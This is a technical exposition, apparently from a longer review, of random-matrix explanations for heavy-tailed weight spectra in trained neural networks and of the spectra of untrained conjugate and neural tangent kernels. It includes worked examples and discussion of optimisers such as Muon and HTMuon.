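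Whether an outlier appears, and whether it lasts, depends on the strength of the teacher. In the main example, no outlier appears below a strength of 1.69. Strong teachers produce a lasting outlier, and intermediate ones produce a temporary outlier. Alignment with the teacher peaks while the temporary outlier exists, which gives a natural time to stop training. With one example per hundred input dimensions, the minimum strength for an outlier rises to about 41. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, any outlier that emerges stays outside the bulk.

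Coeurdoux and colleagues derive the bulk and the condition for an outlier exactly, but they conjecture the division into three outcomes from numerical calculations. They also analyse the sum of the weight matrix and its transpose, rather than WWᵀ, because the mathematics is simpler. The outlier positions given earlier therefore do not apply directly, although the competition between signal and noise is the same.

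The effect does not require exactly two learning speeds. When the input variances followed a power law, simulations again produced temporary outliers for teachers of strength 2 and 3 and a lasting outlier for strength 10. In a two-layer tanh network, outliers aligned with the teacher left the bulk in both layers at the same time and later returned.

Results were more mixed in a small attention model. Its value matrix, which enters the output linearly, showed the temporary outlier. The query and key matrices together determine how much weight each input receives. The query matrix had only a weak signal, while the key matrix had clear outliers that were orthogonal to the teacher.

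### Too many directions for separate outliers

All of these theories assume a small number of learned directions, and this assumption fails when a network has very many outputs. Lauditi and colleagues trained a ResNet on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and found that the bulk itself changed, with most of it shifting toward zero and a tail growing beyond the MP edge. The change was stronger in GPT-style language models trained on four billion tokens of text, one of which had a width of 768 and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens.

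To explain this, Lauditi and colleagues analysed a linear network whose number of outputs grows in proportion to its width. After a single gradient step, the bulk of its spectrum generally no longer follows the Marchenko–Pastur law, because the learned directions are numerous enough to reshape it. Many of these directions can merge into a continuous tail.

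## How heavy tails arise in trained weights

Merging outliers are one of several proposed explanations for heavy tails. Hodgkinson and colleagues compare the main ones, add their own, and check them all against the observation that the eigenvalues of trained weight matrices have a heavy tail but the individual entries do not.

These two facts are compatible because a large eigenvalue doesn't require large entries. In the 500 by 2,000 example, a learned direction of strength 6 produces an outlier near 37, beyond the bulk edge at 2.25. If this signal is spread evenly over the matrix, it changes each entry by only about 0.006, while the typical noise entry has size 0.022. A heavy-tailed spectrum can therefore come from many small, coordinated changes.

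### Independent heavy-tailed entries

The simplest recipe for a heavy-tailed spectrum involves no coordination at all. It fills a matrix with independent heavy-tailed numbers. Suppose the probability that an entry exceeds t in size falls off as t^(−μ). If μ is below 2, the variance is infinite and the MP law no longer applies. The largest entries dwarf everything else in their rows, and each such entry x produces an eigenvalue of about x². The number of entries with x² above λ is proportional to λ^(−μ/2), so the eigenvalue density has the exponent

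α = 1 + μ/2.

Cauchy entries, for example, have μ = 1 and give α = 1.5.

Dong, Heiny and Yao (2026), in *Quadratic Form of Heavy-Tailed Self-Normalized Random Vector*, study such matrices after dividing each row by its length. The resulting spectrum follows what they call the α-heavy Marchenko–Pastur law, where α is the tail index of the entries (μ above), not the exponent of the spectrum. As α rises to 2, this becomes the ordinary MP law. As α falls to 0, one entry dominates each row, so after the division every row has a single non-zero entry, ±1, in a random column. Each non-zero eigenvalue is then the number of rows whose entry falls in a particular column. In a 500 by 2,000 matrix, the largest would usually be 3. At this extreme, dividing by the row lengths removes the heavy tail, which shows that the tail came from a few enormous entries and not from relations between rows.

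The entries of trained matrices are not heavy-tailed, so independent, very large entries don't explain the heavy tail in the spectrum. Shuffling the entries of a matrix tests this directly. The tail would survive the shuffle if such entries caused it, but would disappear if it depended on how the entries are arranged.

The exponents are another difficulty, because independent entries could imitate them only in matrices of limited size. Most of the exponents that Martin and Mahoney fitted lie between 2 and 4, which would require a μ between 2 and 6. When μ is above 2, the entries have finite variance and the bulk approaches the MP law as the matrix grows. When μ is above 4, the largest eigenvalue also converges to the bulk edge.

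### Random multiplication during training

In 1973 the mathematician Harry Kesten described another source of power laws: repeated multiplication by random factors. Stochastic gradient descent can work this way. For a single weight w and a batch whose loss has curvature h, a step with learning rate η gives

w ← (1 − ηh)·w + noise.

The curvature varies between batches, so the multiplier 1 − ηh is random. If it usually shrinks w but sometimes enlarges it, w settles into a distribution with a power-law tail. The tail index μ is the positive number for which the average of |1 − ηh|^μ equals 1.

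Suppose ηh is 0.5 for half of the batches and 2.5 for the other half. The multiplier is then 0.5 or −1.5. One step of each kind shrinks w to 0.75 times its size, so w does not grow indefinitely. But ten enlarging steps in a row, which have a probability of 1 in 1,024, multiply its size by about 58. The average size of the multiplier is exactly 1, so the tail exponent μ is 1, as for the Cauchy distribution. Halving the learning rate changes the multipliers to 0.75 and −0.25. Neither enlarges w, so the power law disappears. It also disappears if the curvature is averaged over a very large batch, because the multiplier is then always −0.5.

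The mechanism agrees with the experimental finding that small batches produce heavier tails, but it makes the individual weights heavy-tailed. Hodgkinson and colleagues say that, in its current form, it seems to operate mainly when training is chaotic. They leave open whether a similar recursion could act on the eigenvalues directly. If random matrices multiplied the whole weight matrix at each step, its singular values might spread out without any entry becoming unusually large.

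### Power laws in the data

A popular hypothesis is that the tail comes from the data. The covariance matrices of many data sets, including CIFAR-10 and large text collections, have spectra that fall off roughly as power laws, and a network's weights might inherit this shape.

Hodgkinson and colleagues give conditions under which this happens. Let Σ be the covariance matrix, and let M₀ be the network's feature matrix for data without correlations. The feature matrix for the real data is then

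M = Σ^(1/2) M₀ Σ^(1/2).

Suppose the share of Σ's eigenvalues above z falls off as z^(−a), and M₀ has a lighter tail, with a finite moment of order a + 1. Then the share of M's eigenvalues above z also falls off as z^(−a). The network affects the constant multiplying z^(−a) but not the exponent. Hodgkinson and colleagues call this "power-law in, power-law out".

The result implies that if the data were the only cause, all architectures trained on the same data would have the same exponent, but measured exponents differ between architectures. This may not rule out the hypothesis, because architecture could change the exponent when M doesn't have this simple form, as happens in some specialised models. The batch-size experiment is stronger evidence against the hypothesis, because Martin and Mahoney kept both the data and the architecture of the reduced AlexNet fixed, and one of its layers still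 went from Random-like to Heavy-tailed as the batches shrank. The data may well contribute to the tail, but something in the training process has to determine how much of that contribution reaches the weights.

### Outliers that merge with the bulk

A tail can also form from learned directions, if there are enough of them and their strengths vary widely. Suppose the k-th strongest direction has a singular value proportional to k^(−s). Its eigenvalue is proportional to k^(−2s), so the number of eigenvalues above λ is proportional to λ^(−1/(2s)), and the density has the exponent

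α = 1 + 1/(2s).

In the 500 by 2,000 example, let the strengths be θ = 6/√k, so that s = 0.5 and α = 2. The BBP formula gives these positions:

| Rank k | Strength θ | Eigenvalue | Gap to the next eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.00 | 37.3 | 18.0 |
| 2 | 4.24 | 19.3 | 6.0 |
| 10 | 1.90 | 4.9 | 0.32 |
| 40 | 0.95 | 2.43 | 0.015 |
| 71 | 0.71 | 2.25 (bulk edge) | – |

The first few eigenvalues are clearly outliers. By rank 40, the gaps are about as small as the random fluctuations of the largest noise eigenvalue, and the boundary between the outliers and the bulk is no longer visible. The numbers are approximate because the BBP formula assumes that there are few signals compared with the size of the matrix.

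In *From Spikes to Heavy Tails*, Kothapalli, Pang and colleagues (2025) produced heavy-tailed weight spectra in two-layer networks without gradient noise. They used gradient descent and Adam, with large learning rates chosen to suit each optimiser. They found that the learning rate strongly influences whether the spectrum has the Bulk+Spikes shape or a heavy tail early in training, and that these shapes can help the network predict new data. Similarly, the exponent of Wang and colleagues' Adam-trained student fell mostly early in training.

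This experiment also shows that heavy tails can arise without Kesten's mechanism, which requires random multipliers, because training without gradient noise has none. Random multiplication may still strengthen a tail.

The merging of outliers does not explain the power law itself. Seventy learned directions of equal strength would produce a second hump, like the one in InceptionV3, rather than a tail. The exponent depends on how quickly the strengths decline, which something else must determine, such as the data covariance, the task or the optimiser.

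### Structured matrices and weak repulsion

Hodgkinson and colleagues propose that heavy tails come from structure in the matrix, which weakens the repulsion between its eigenvalues. A symmetric 2 by 2 matrix shows the connection. If its diagonal entries are a and b and its off-diagonal entry is c, the gap between its eigenvalues is

√((a − b)² + 4c²).

The gap closes only if both a = b and c = 0, which is unlikely, so the eigenvalues rarely come close together. If some structure forces c to be zero, the eigenvectors are fixed and the gap closes whenever a = b, so the eigenvalues no longer repel each other. In larger matrices, constraining the eigenvectors also weakens the repulsion.

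The full model starts from a simplified picture of training as a compromise between lowering the loss and staying close to the initial random distribution. A temperature sets how much randomness remains. Let Φ be the matrix of last-hidden-layer features, with one row per example. For fixed Φ, training the last layer is a regression problem. Averaging over all possible last layers gives Φ a score, its marginal likelihood, and training favours features with a high score. For M = ΦΦᵀ, after a small adjustment, this leads to the probability density

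q(M) ∝ (det M)^(−a) · exp(−b·tr(ΣM⁻¹)) · π(M),

where a and b are positive constants, Σ is now the matrix of inner products between labels, and π is the density before training. Hodgkinson and colleagues derive the same form for the NTK when the network is nearly linear in its weights, and adopt it as a working assumption for trained feature matrices in general.

The difficult part is π, which depends on the architecture. They replace its effect on the eigenvalues with a single repulsion term, |λᵢ − λⱼ|^(κ/N), for every pair of the N eigenvalues. Written for the reciprocals of the eigenvalues, which are the relevant quantities for weights, the joint density becomes

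q(λ₁, …, λ_N) ∝ ∏ᵢ λᵢ^(κ(1−γ)/(2γ) − 1) · exp(−κλᵢ/(2γ)) × ∏ᵢ<ⱼ |λᵢ − λⱼ|^(κ/N).

Here γ, which lies between 0 and 1, plays the role of the aspect ratio. An ordinary real random matrix has a repulsion exponent of 1, which means κ = N. The ensemble is called *high-temperature Marchenko–Pastur* (HTMP) because physicists treat such eigenvalues as charged particles, for which weak repulsion corresponds to a high temperature.

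As N grows with κ fixed, the spectrum converges to the HTMP law. With y = κx/(2γ), its density is

ρ(x) = C · y^(κ/(2γ) − κ/2 − 1) · e^(−y) / |U(κ/2, 1 + κ/2 − κ/(2γ), −y)|²,

where C = κ/(2γ·Γ(κ/2 + 1)·Γ(κ/(2γ))), Γ is the gamma function, and U is Tricomi's confluent hypergeometric function, which standard software can compute. If κ grows without limit along with N, the result is the MP law with aspect ratio γ.

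The joint density shows why. Each eigenvalue feels a confining force and the combined repulsion of all the others, and both are proportional to κ. When κ is large, these forces overwhelm chance, so the eigenvalues take up nearly fixed positions and the spectrum has a sharp edge. When κ is small, chance scatters them widely. The mean eigenvalue is always 1, and the moments that Wilson and co-authors derived in 2026 give the variance as

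γ(1 + 2/κ).

The MP law has variance γ. The variance is 1.4 times as large at κ = 5.5, about twice as large at κ = 1.9, and about 2,000 times as large at κ = 0.001.

To connect κ with structure, Hodgkinson and colleagues looked for the value of κ that best approximates each of several kinds of structured matrix. Each matrix is an n × n grid of m × m blocks. In an NTK matrix, n is the number of examples and m is the number of outputs. For diagonal, block-diagonal and unstructured matrices, they obtained κ by counting the pairs of eigenvalues that repel each other. For the other two kinds, they fitted formulas to numerical results.

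| Structure | κ | κ for m = 10, n = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal | 0 | 0 |
| Block-diagonal, all blocks sharing the same eigenvectors | m/n − 1/(2n) | 0.095 |
| Block-diagonal, blocks unrelated | (m − 1)·mn/(mn − 1) | 9.0 |
| Kronecker-like: eigenvectors built from one m × m and one n × n matrix | n/m + m/n | 10.1 |
| No structure | mn | 1,000 |

Researchers have suggested that the activation and NTK matrices of real networks are approximately Kronecker-like. By this table, such structure alone would often not produce a heavy tail. With ten classes and 50,000 training examples, κ would be about 5,000, and the variance would exceed the MP law's by only 0.04%. A heavy tail would require more rigid structure, or about as many outputs as examples. But Hodgkinson and colleagues' model combines structure with correlations in the data and a temperature that falls during training.

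### The HTMP law for weights

Proposition 5.3 carries the model over to the last layer's weights. Among all the last layers that fit the labels Y exactly, the one with the smallest norm is W = Φ⁺Y, where Φ⁺ is the pseudoinverse of Φ. Therefore

WᵀW = Yᵀ(ΦΦᵀ)⁻¹Y,

and its non-zero eigenvalues are the reciprocals of the eigenvalues of Σ⁻¹M. If the density of M has the assumed form, and the density before training contributes only the weak repulsion term, the suitably rescaled spectrum of WᵀW converges to the HTMP law.

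The proof assumes that the label matrix Σ = YYᵀ has full rank, which requires at least as many outputs as training examples, and ordinary classifiers have far fewer. The proposition also doesn't cover hidden layers, so applying the law to them is an extrapolation.

A further limitation concerns the tail itself. For large x, the density behaves like

x^(κ/(2γ) + κ/2 − 1) · exp(−κx/(2γ)),

so an exponential factor cuts off the weight tail. For kernels, by contrast, the same ensemble gives a true power law, because taking reciprocals turns the behaviour near zero into the upper tail. Hodgkinson and colleagues describe the weight tail as an exponentially truncated power law, a form that often fits trained weights well. But the power factor here never falls faster than 1/x, and for many values of κ it rises. On logarithmic axes, the tail can reach a downward slope of 2 only where κx/(2γ) exceeds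 1. Three times farther out the slope is then above 4, and ten times farther out it is above 11. The law can describe a broad bulk without a sharp edge, but it can't produce a stable exponent between 2 and 4 over a tenfold range.

To test the law on trained weights, Hodgkinson and colleagues trained a reduced AlexNet on CIFAR-10 at six batch sizes and examined a 1,000 by 3,072 hidden layer, for which γ = 0.3255. At batch sizes of 1,000, 800 and 250, the MP law described the bulk, with outliers at 800 and 250. At 100 and 50, the HTMP law fitted with κ = 5.5 and κ = 1.9, respectively. At a batch size of 5, the matrix lost much of its rank, κ fell to 0.001, and the network no longer learned the task well. The learning rate was 2 divided by the batch size, so it rose from 0.002 to 0.4 as the batches shrank. The effects of smaller batches and higher learning rates therefore cannot be separated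 in this experiment.

The fits show that the law has a suitable shape, but they do not test the proposed cause, because Hodgkinson and colleagues chose κ to match each spectrum instead of measuring it from the structure of the matrix. The model can be tested independently because it also predicts the gaps between neighbouring eigenvalues. With κ = 1.9 and N = 1,000, the repulsion exponent is 0.0019, so the eigenvalues should be spaced almost like independent points. Thamm and colleagues found instead that neighbouring singular values repel each other almost as strongly as in an ordinary random matrix, even in AlexNet, whose fully connected layers have heavy tails.

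A weaker form of the model could still be consistent with this result, because a little leftover noise can be enough to restore normal repulsion between neighbouring eigenvalues. The HTMP law would then describe the overall shape of the spectrum correctly, but the joint density behind it would be wrong at short distances. The law is better supported as a description than as an explanation, because no one has yet derived κ from the structure of a trained matrix and then used it to predict the matrix's spectrum.

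### Why a larger κ can look heavier

In the 2025 paper, a smaller κ means a heavier tail. *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality* (Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues, 2026) uses the same family of laws, but in it a larger κ gives a heavier tail if a second parameter, β, stays fixed. Both statements are correct because the two papers use different normalisations.

The 2026 version replaces the factor exp(−κx/(2γ)) with exp(−βx), where β is free. The mean and variance are then

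mean = κ/(2γβ) and variance = κ(κ/2 + 1)/(2γβ²).

With γ = 0.5 and β = 1, raising κ from 1 to 4 raises the mean from 1 to 4 and the standard deviation from 1.2 to 3.5. More eigenvalues exceed any given large value, so the tail is heavier in absolute terms. But the ratio of the standard deviation to the mean falls from 1.2 to 0.87. The variance divided by the squared mean is γ(1 + 2/κ) for every β, as in the 2025 version. Setting β = κ/(2γ) fixes the mean at 1 and recovers that version.

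The 2025 convention is the right one for classifying spectra by shape, because multiplying all the weights by a constant should not change a spectrum's type. The ratio κ/β, which Wilson and colleagues call scale-based heaviness, equals 2γ times the mean eigenvalue, so it measures the size of the weights, not the shape of their spectrum.

Wilson and colleagues fitted the law to the final layers of Pythia language models at successive stages of training, after subtracting the smallest eigenvalue, and found that κ rose. The shifted spectrum therefore became narrower relative to its mean, which means a lighter tail in the 2025 sense. These fits reveal little about the most extreme eigenvalues, because for some matrices they removed the five largest and five smallest before fitting.

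### The role of the optimiser

Several of these explanations depend on how the optimiser turns gradients into weight changes. The form of the update affects this, as do batch size and learning rate.

Adam's first step moves nearly every weight by the full learning rate, however small its gradient. In the student network from the first section, a learning rate of 0.092 gives a scaled update with a Frobenius norm of about 3.6. By the earlier estimate, an update of norm 1.41 is enough to fit all the labels. If a tenth of the squared norm of Adam's first step lies along one direction, that direction crosses the BBP threshold immediately. The perturbation inequality also allows more than 300 of the 1,000 singular values to move by more than 0.2 in this step, compared with 50 for the update of norm 1.41. Adam's steps are therefore large enough to allow a heavy tail, though they need not produce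 one.

Muon, a newer optimiser used to train large language models such as Moonshot's Kimi K2, directly changes the spectrum of the update. It keeps a running average of each layer's gradients, called the momentum matrix, and decomposes it as USVᵀ, where S contains the singular values. It then sets all the singular values to 1 and updates the weights with UVᵀ, so every direction contributes equally to the update even though gradients usually concentrate on a few directions.

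In *HTMuon*, Pang, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue that this suppresses heavy tails in the trained weights and amplifies noise, because the directions with small singular values tend to be the noisiest. They trained LLaMA language models with 60 and 135 million parameters, using Muon and a variant called COSMOS. Muon gave lighter tails, measured by the average exponent α, and higher perplexity than COSMOS. This shows that the optimiser affects the tails, but not that the lighter tails caused the worse predictions, because the two optimisers also differ in other ways.

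A tail can still develop under Muon. A direction that recurs in every update grows in proportion to the number of steps, while noise directions that change at random grow only in proportion to the square root of that number. After 10,000 steps, a persistent direction can be a hundred times as strong as a random one, even though both have the same strength in each update.

Pang and colleagues also compared two implementations of Muon, one that computes UVᵀ exactly and the one used in practice, which approximates it with a fast iteration that leaves many singular values noticeably different from 1. The approximate version achieved lower perplexity. They take this as evidence that equal weights are not ideal, since the iteration gives noisy directions somewhat less weight. But they ran both versions at the same learning rate, so the exact version might have done better at a rate tuned for it.

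Their own optimiser, HTMuon, raises the singular values to a power p between 0 and 1, so the update is US^pVᵀ. With p = 0 it is Muon, and with p = 1 it is ordinary gradient descent with momentum. If the singular values of the momentum matrix decline as k^(−s), the exponent of the update is

α = 1 + 1/(2sp).

Their default, p = 0.125, changes Muon's update only modestly. For s = 1 and 500 directions, the largest singular value of the momentum matrix is 500 times the smallest. HTMuon reduces this ratio to about 2.2, and Muon reduces it to 1. The tail exponent is 1.5 for the momentum matrix and 5 for HTMuon's update, and an exponent of 5 is still a light tail by the standards of trained weights. Pang and colleagues nonetheless report that both the updates and the trained weights have heavier tails than with Muon.

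They measured these perplexities on C4, a large collection of web text:

| Model size | HTMuon | Muon | AdamW | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million parameters | 27.88 | 28.80 | 31.85 | 32.21 |
| 135 million parameters | 21.25 | 22.23 | 23.33 | 23.01 |
| 350 million parameters | 16.79 | 16.81 | 16.96 | 17.11 |

HTMuon's advantage over Muon is close to 1 for the two smaller models but only 0.02 for the largest one in the table. Pang and colleagues report that faster versions of HTMuon also beat Muon on a billion-parameter model. Muon beats Adam and AdamW at all three sizes, even though its updates have no tail. The best update in these experiments lies between Muon's equal weights and the momentum matrix's raw singular values, and is much closer to Muon's.

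## What kernel spectra look like before training

Untrained weight matrices follow the MP law, so an analyst can compare trained ones with it. No universal law plays this role for kernel matrices, because their untrained spectra also depend on the data. If the first of the three types meant "still follows the MP law", most untrained kernels would not belong to it.

### A random layer as a linear map plus noise

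To predict the untrained spectrum, theorists replace the nonlinear layer with a linear one that has almost the same eigenvalues. Take the two-layer network from the first section, with Gaussian weights and with inputs whose squared length is close to d. Each hidden unit receives a number g that is close to standard Gaussian and outputs φ(g). Assume that φ(g) has mean 0 and variance 1. The replacement then takes four steps:

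1. Split the output into b₁g and a remainder, where b₁ is the average of g·φ(g). The remainder is uncorrelated with g and has variance 1 − b₁².
2. Compare two inputs x and z. The numbers g and g′ that a unit receives from them have correlation ρ = x·z/d, which is of order 1/√d for unrelated inputs. Expanding φ in Hermite polynomials, which are uncorrelated with one another for Gaussian g, shows that the average of φ(g)φ(g′) is b₁²ρ + b₂²ρ² + b₃²ρ³ + …, where b₂, b₃ and so on are the coefficients of the expansion.
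3. The term b₁²ρ comes from the linear parts, and all the others come from the remainders. Since ρ² is only of order 1/d, the remainders for different inputs are almost uncorrelated.
4. Replace the remainders with a matrix N of independent standard Gaussian noise.

If the inputs are the columns of a matrix X, the result is

φ(WX/√d) ≈ b₁·WX/√d + √(1 − b₁²)·N.

Liao and Mahoney call such a replacement a *linear equivalent*. Its slope can differ from the slope of φ at zero. For tanh, they obtain 0.606 rather than 1, because g varies over the whole Gaussian range and tanh flattens away from zero. After rescaling tanh to variance 1, b₁² is about 0.93, so about 93% of the features' variance is linear in the input and the other 7% acts as noise. For a centred and rescaled ReLU, the linear share is 73%.

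Step 3 needs care because many tiny entries can add up, as in the 500 by 2,000 example. Here each row of the kernel has n neglected entries of order 1/d. Their squares add up to about n/d², which vanishes in the proportional limit, so they don't change the bulk. But ρ² is never negative and averages 1/d, so the neglected terms add roughly the same constant, b₂²/d, to every entry. A constant matrix has one large eigenvalue, which can produce an outlier.

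### The deformed Marchenko–Pastur law

Averaged over the random weights, the CK is approximately (1 − b₁²)I + b₁²·XᵀX/d, where I is the identity matrix. Each eigenvalue λ of the data matrix XᵀX/d thus becomes (1 − b₁²) + b₁²λ. A real network has only h hidden units with which to estimate this average, and the estimation error spreads the eigenvalues further. Fan and Wang prove that in the proportional limit the spectrum of the CK is

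MP(n/h) ⊠ ((1 − b₁²) + b₁²·μ₀),

where μ₀ is the spectrum of the data matrix and MP(n/h) is the MP law with ratio n/h and scale 1. This is a *deformed MP law*.

The symbol ⊠ stands for *free multiplicative convolution*, the rule that gives the spectrum of a product of two large matrices from their individual spectra alone. It applies when both matrices have non-negative eigenvalues and one has been randomly rotated, so that their eigenvectors are unrelated. It is the matrix counterpart of the rule that gives the distribution of a product of two independent random numbers.

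The result usually has no simple formula, but a computer can find it within seconds. Let γ = n/h, and let m(z) be the average of 1/(λ − z) over the eigenvalues λ of the kernel. Then m solves

m(z) = average of 1 / (x(1 − γ − γz·m(z)) − z),

where x runs over the shifted and scaled data spectrum. The imaginary part of m just above the real axis, divided by π, is the density. The plain MP law returns if b₁ = 0, as for a centred cosine, and the data spectrum then has no effect on the bulk.

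A row sum shows how far the deformed law departs from the plain one. Each off-diagonal entry of the CK contains b₁²ρ and a sampling error with variance of about 1/h. For inputs with independent Gaussian entries, ρ has variance 1/d. Adding up the squares along a row gives the variance of the eigenvalues:

n/h + b₁⁴·n/d.

Under the plain MP law, the variance of the kernel's eigenvalues is n/h, the number of examples divided by the number of hidden units. Wang and colleagues' student uses 2,000 examples, 1,500 hidden units, 1,000 inputs and a tanh activation, so this term is 1.33. A second term, absent from the MP law, adds 1.73 and brings the variance to 3.06, more than twice the MP value.

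This student's untrained CK could easily be misread as heavy-tailed, even though its weights and inputs are pure noise. An MP curve with the correct ratio and average eigenvalue ends at 4.64, but the deformed law extends to about 9.2, and roughly 130 of the 1,500 non-zero eigenvalues lie beyond the MP edge. These eigenvalues thin out gradually, with no gap, much like the Bulk-decay phase in a weight matrix.

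In deeper networks the same rule applies at every layer, with the previous layer's spectrum in place of μ₀. Each layer's variance is n/h plus b₁⁴ times the previous layer's variance. For tanh, b₁⁴ is 0.87, so the influence of the data fades slowly with depth. In a deep network with layers of equal width, the variance approaches 7.5 times n/h, so depth alone can make a kernel spectrum much broader than the MP law.

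Fan and Wang checked the law on a network with five hidden layers of 6,000 units, using 3,000 Gaussian examples, and the predicted curves closely matched the eigenvalue histograms. They caution that the theorem describes the bulk and does not locate the largest eigenvalues.

### The neural tangent kernel

The NTK of the two-layer network is the CK plus a term from the first-layer weights. An entry of that term is x·z/d multiplied by an average of vᵢ²φ′(g)φ′(g′) over the hidden units. For two different inputs, g and g′ are almost independent, so this average is close to the square of the mean slope, which equals b₁². On the diagonal, g and g′ are the same number, and the average is the mean squared slope, a. The bulk of the NTK is therefore the same as that of

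CK + b₁²·XᵀX/d + (a − b₁²)I.

Fan and Wang find that the NTK of a network with more hidden layers has the same structure, a multiple of the identity plus a weighted sum of the data matrix and every layer's conjugate kernel. If the network has several outputs, the NTK blocks that link different outputs have a negligible effect on the bulk, so the spectrum has the same shape as for one output.

The identity term raises every eigenvalue of the NTK by the same amount, about 0.25 for the rescaled tanh, where a is about 1.18. The student's data matrix has 1,000 zero eigenvalues, and its CK has at least 500 because the CK's rank cannot exceed the number of hidden units. The shift leaves the NTK with none. The proof of the invariance theorem uses this gap above zero as its lower bound on the NTK's eigenvalues. The gap also prevents the usual MP curve from fitting the NTK, since the curve's two parameters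 set its width and scale but cannot shift it.

The theory assumes that different inputs are nearly perpendicular, but photographs are not. Fan and Wang report that the cosines between CIFAR-10 images typically range from −0.5 to 0.5, compared with about −0.02 to 0.02 for Gaussian inputs of the same dimension. The CK spectrum still matched the theory's prediction on these images. The NTK spectrum matched only after they removed the ten strongest principal components from the data, which narrowed the range to about −0.2 to 0.2. A formula for the initial NTK is therefore less reliable on real data than one for the initial CK.

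### When the width far exceeds the sample size

When n and the width h both grow but h grows faster, n/h tends to zero and the sampling noise disappears. *Deformed semicircle law and concentration of nonlinear random matrices* (Wang and Zhu, 2021) studies this ultra-wide case and shows that the CK differs from its average over the weights by an amount of order √(n/h). When this difference is divided by √(n/h), its eigenvalues follow a *deformed semicircle law*, the free multiplicative convolution of the semicircle law with the same shifted data spectrum as before.

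When one side of a matrix is much longer than the other, the MP law, once centered and rescaled, approaches a semicircle. The 100-to-1 matrix in the first section had a bulk from 0.81 to 1.21, almost symmetric about 1. Subtracting 1 and dividing by √0.01 stretches it to roughly −2 to 2, the range of the standard semicircle. If b₁ = 0, the limiting spectrum of the difference doesn't depend on the data and follows the plain semicircle law. Wang and Zhu confirmed this in simulations with a cosine activation, about 2,000 examples and 200,000 hidden units. The NTK has the same limiting law, because its additional term fluctuates less than the CK does.

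The semicircle describes the kernel's difference from its average, so a histogram of the kernel itself will not show it. In a very wide network, the kernel's bulk is the data spectrum, shifted and scaled. If Wang and colleagues' student network were that wide, half of its CK eigenvalues would lie near 0.07 and the other half between 0.23 and 5.5. At its actual width of 1,500, the bulk reaches 9.2. Two untrained networks can therefore have quite different spectra on the same data just because their widths differ.

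### Outliers and tails without learning

The largest outlier often comes from the constant that an uncentred activation adds to every entry of the kernel. In Liao and Mahoney's formula for the average kernel, this constant is b₀², where b₀ is the mean of φ(g). It adds an eigenvalue of about b₀²n along the vector whose entries are all equal. For plain ReLU, b₀² is 0.159, so with n = 2,000 examples the outlier is near 318, while the remaining eigenvalues average about 0.34.

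Centring the activation removes this outlier but not all others. *Eigen-Spike Emergence and Quadratic Equivalents for Conjugate Kernels on Nonlinearly Separable Data* (Cranston, Kemp and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with random weights and pure Gaussian noise as data. The paper uses 6,000 examples, 1,000 inputs, 1,000 hidden units and the activation cos(αg), centred and rescaled to variance 1. Cosine is symmetric, so b₁ = 0 and the bulk follows the plain MP law, which here runs from 2.10 to 11.90.

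The quadratic coefficient b₂ matters in two ways. The neglected terms b₂²ρ² add about b₂²/d to every entry, which amounts to a signal of squared strength b₂²n/d along the constant vector. In addition, the inputs differ slightly in length. A longer input gives the hidden units numbers with a larger variance, and the average activation is then no longer exactly zero. This creates another signal, along the vector of input lengths, and its squared strength is also b₂²n/d. If t denotes this squared strength, each signal produces an outlier at

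(1 + t)(1 + (n/h)/t), provided that t exceeds √(n/h).

The threshold here is √6 ≈ 2.45. For α = 2, b₂² is 0.30 and t is 1.8, so no outlier appears. For α = 1.5, b₂² is 0.67 and t is 4.0, which gives two outliers near 5 × 2.5 = 12.5. Cranston and colleagues' simulations match both predictions.

The data have no classes, and the outliers of the α = 1.5 kernel reflect only the shape of the activation and the lengths of the inputs. The procedure for weight matrices would still classify this kernel as bulk with outliers. The MP fit is excellent, and the outliers lie about fifteen times the Tracy–Widom scale beyond the edge, so the edge test would decisively reject noise. In a three-class problem, the number of outliers would also match the K−1 that Meng and Yao expect from classes.

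Cranston and colleagues show that such outliers cannot occur for this kind of data if b₂² is no larger than b₁². This condition holds for GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU common in language models, and for tanh, whose b₂ is zero.

Class structure in the data can also produce outliers. If the examples form clusters, the data matrix is noise plus a low-rank signal that contains the cluster centres. The linear part of the layer carries this signal into the kernel, where it produces outliers if it is strong enough to pass a BBP threshold. These outliers describe the data, but they appear even when the weights are random.

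The data can also produce a tail. In the deformed law, the kernel inherits the upper end of the data spectrum, so a power-law covariance should give the untrained kernel a power-law tail with the same exponent. This is the "power-law in, power-law out" result of Hodgkinson and colleagues, applied before training. Fan and Wang's theorem does not cover this case, because it requires the largest eigenvalue of the data matrix to stay bounded. In their experiments with 10,000 images of aeroplanes and cars, an untrained network with four hidden layers had a largest CK eigenvalue of about 500, compared with an average of about 1. A classifier fitted to the two leading components labelled only 51.4% of the images correctly, barely better than guessing.

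Wang and colleagues also found outliers in the initial NTK of a small convolutional network trained on real images from two CIFAR-10 classes. They suggest that these outliers are why no new ones appeared during training. They did not test the architecture and the images separately, so either could have caused the initial outliers.

### Where the linear equivalent fails

The linear equivalent predicts that an untrained kernel reveals only structure that a linear method can already detect. Cranston and colleagues test its limits on XOR ("exclusive or") data. The examples form four noisy clusters, one at each end of two perpendicular axes, and clusters on the same axis share a label. Both classes are therefore centred on the origin, and no straight line separates them.

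The baseline experiment uses 5,000 examples and a network with 15,000 inputs, 15,000 hidden units, random weights and a centred ReLU activation. The signal-to-noise ratio r² is 36, where r² is the squared distance of a cluster centre from the origin divided by the noise variance per coordinate. The CK has two outlier eigenvalues. Plotted along the two leading eigenvectors, the examples form four separate clouds, still in the XOR arrangement, so a linear classifier fails there too. Cranston and colleagues prove that no outlier eigenvector overlaps with the labels if r² stays fixed in the proportional limit.

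A Taylor expansion explains the failure and also when it ends. A cluster centre changes the number that a hidden unit receives by a small amount s, of order r/√d, and so changes its output by about

φ′(g)·s + φ″(g)·s²/2.

At opposite ends of an axis, s has opposite signs, so the linear term distinguishes the two ends even though they have the same label. The quadratic term is the same at both ends but differs between the axes, so it is the term needed to predict the labels. This term is tiny because, with r = 6, s is about 0.05 and s² is about 0.0024.

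The *quadratic equivalent* keeps both terms. It represents the features as the response to pure noise, plus a low-rank linear signal, plus a low-rank quadratic signal. The part of the quadratic signal that matches the labels has strength

b₂·r²·√(n/2)/d.

In the baseline this is 0.06, far too weak to produce an outlier. When Cranston and colleagues raised only r², to 1,225, this value rose to 2.0 and two more outliers appeared. The eigenvector of one of them separated the classes. The two cluster outliers moved out to 153.9 and 153.1, close to the leading-order prediction of 150. In the proportional limit, the quadratic signal remains visible only if r² grows like √n, which is a very strong signal.

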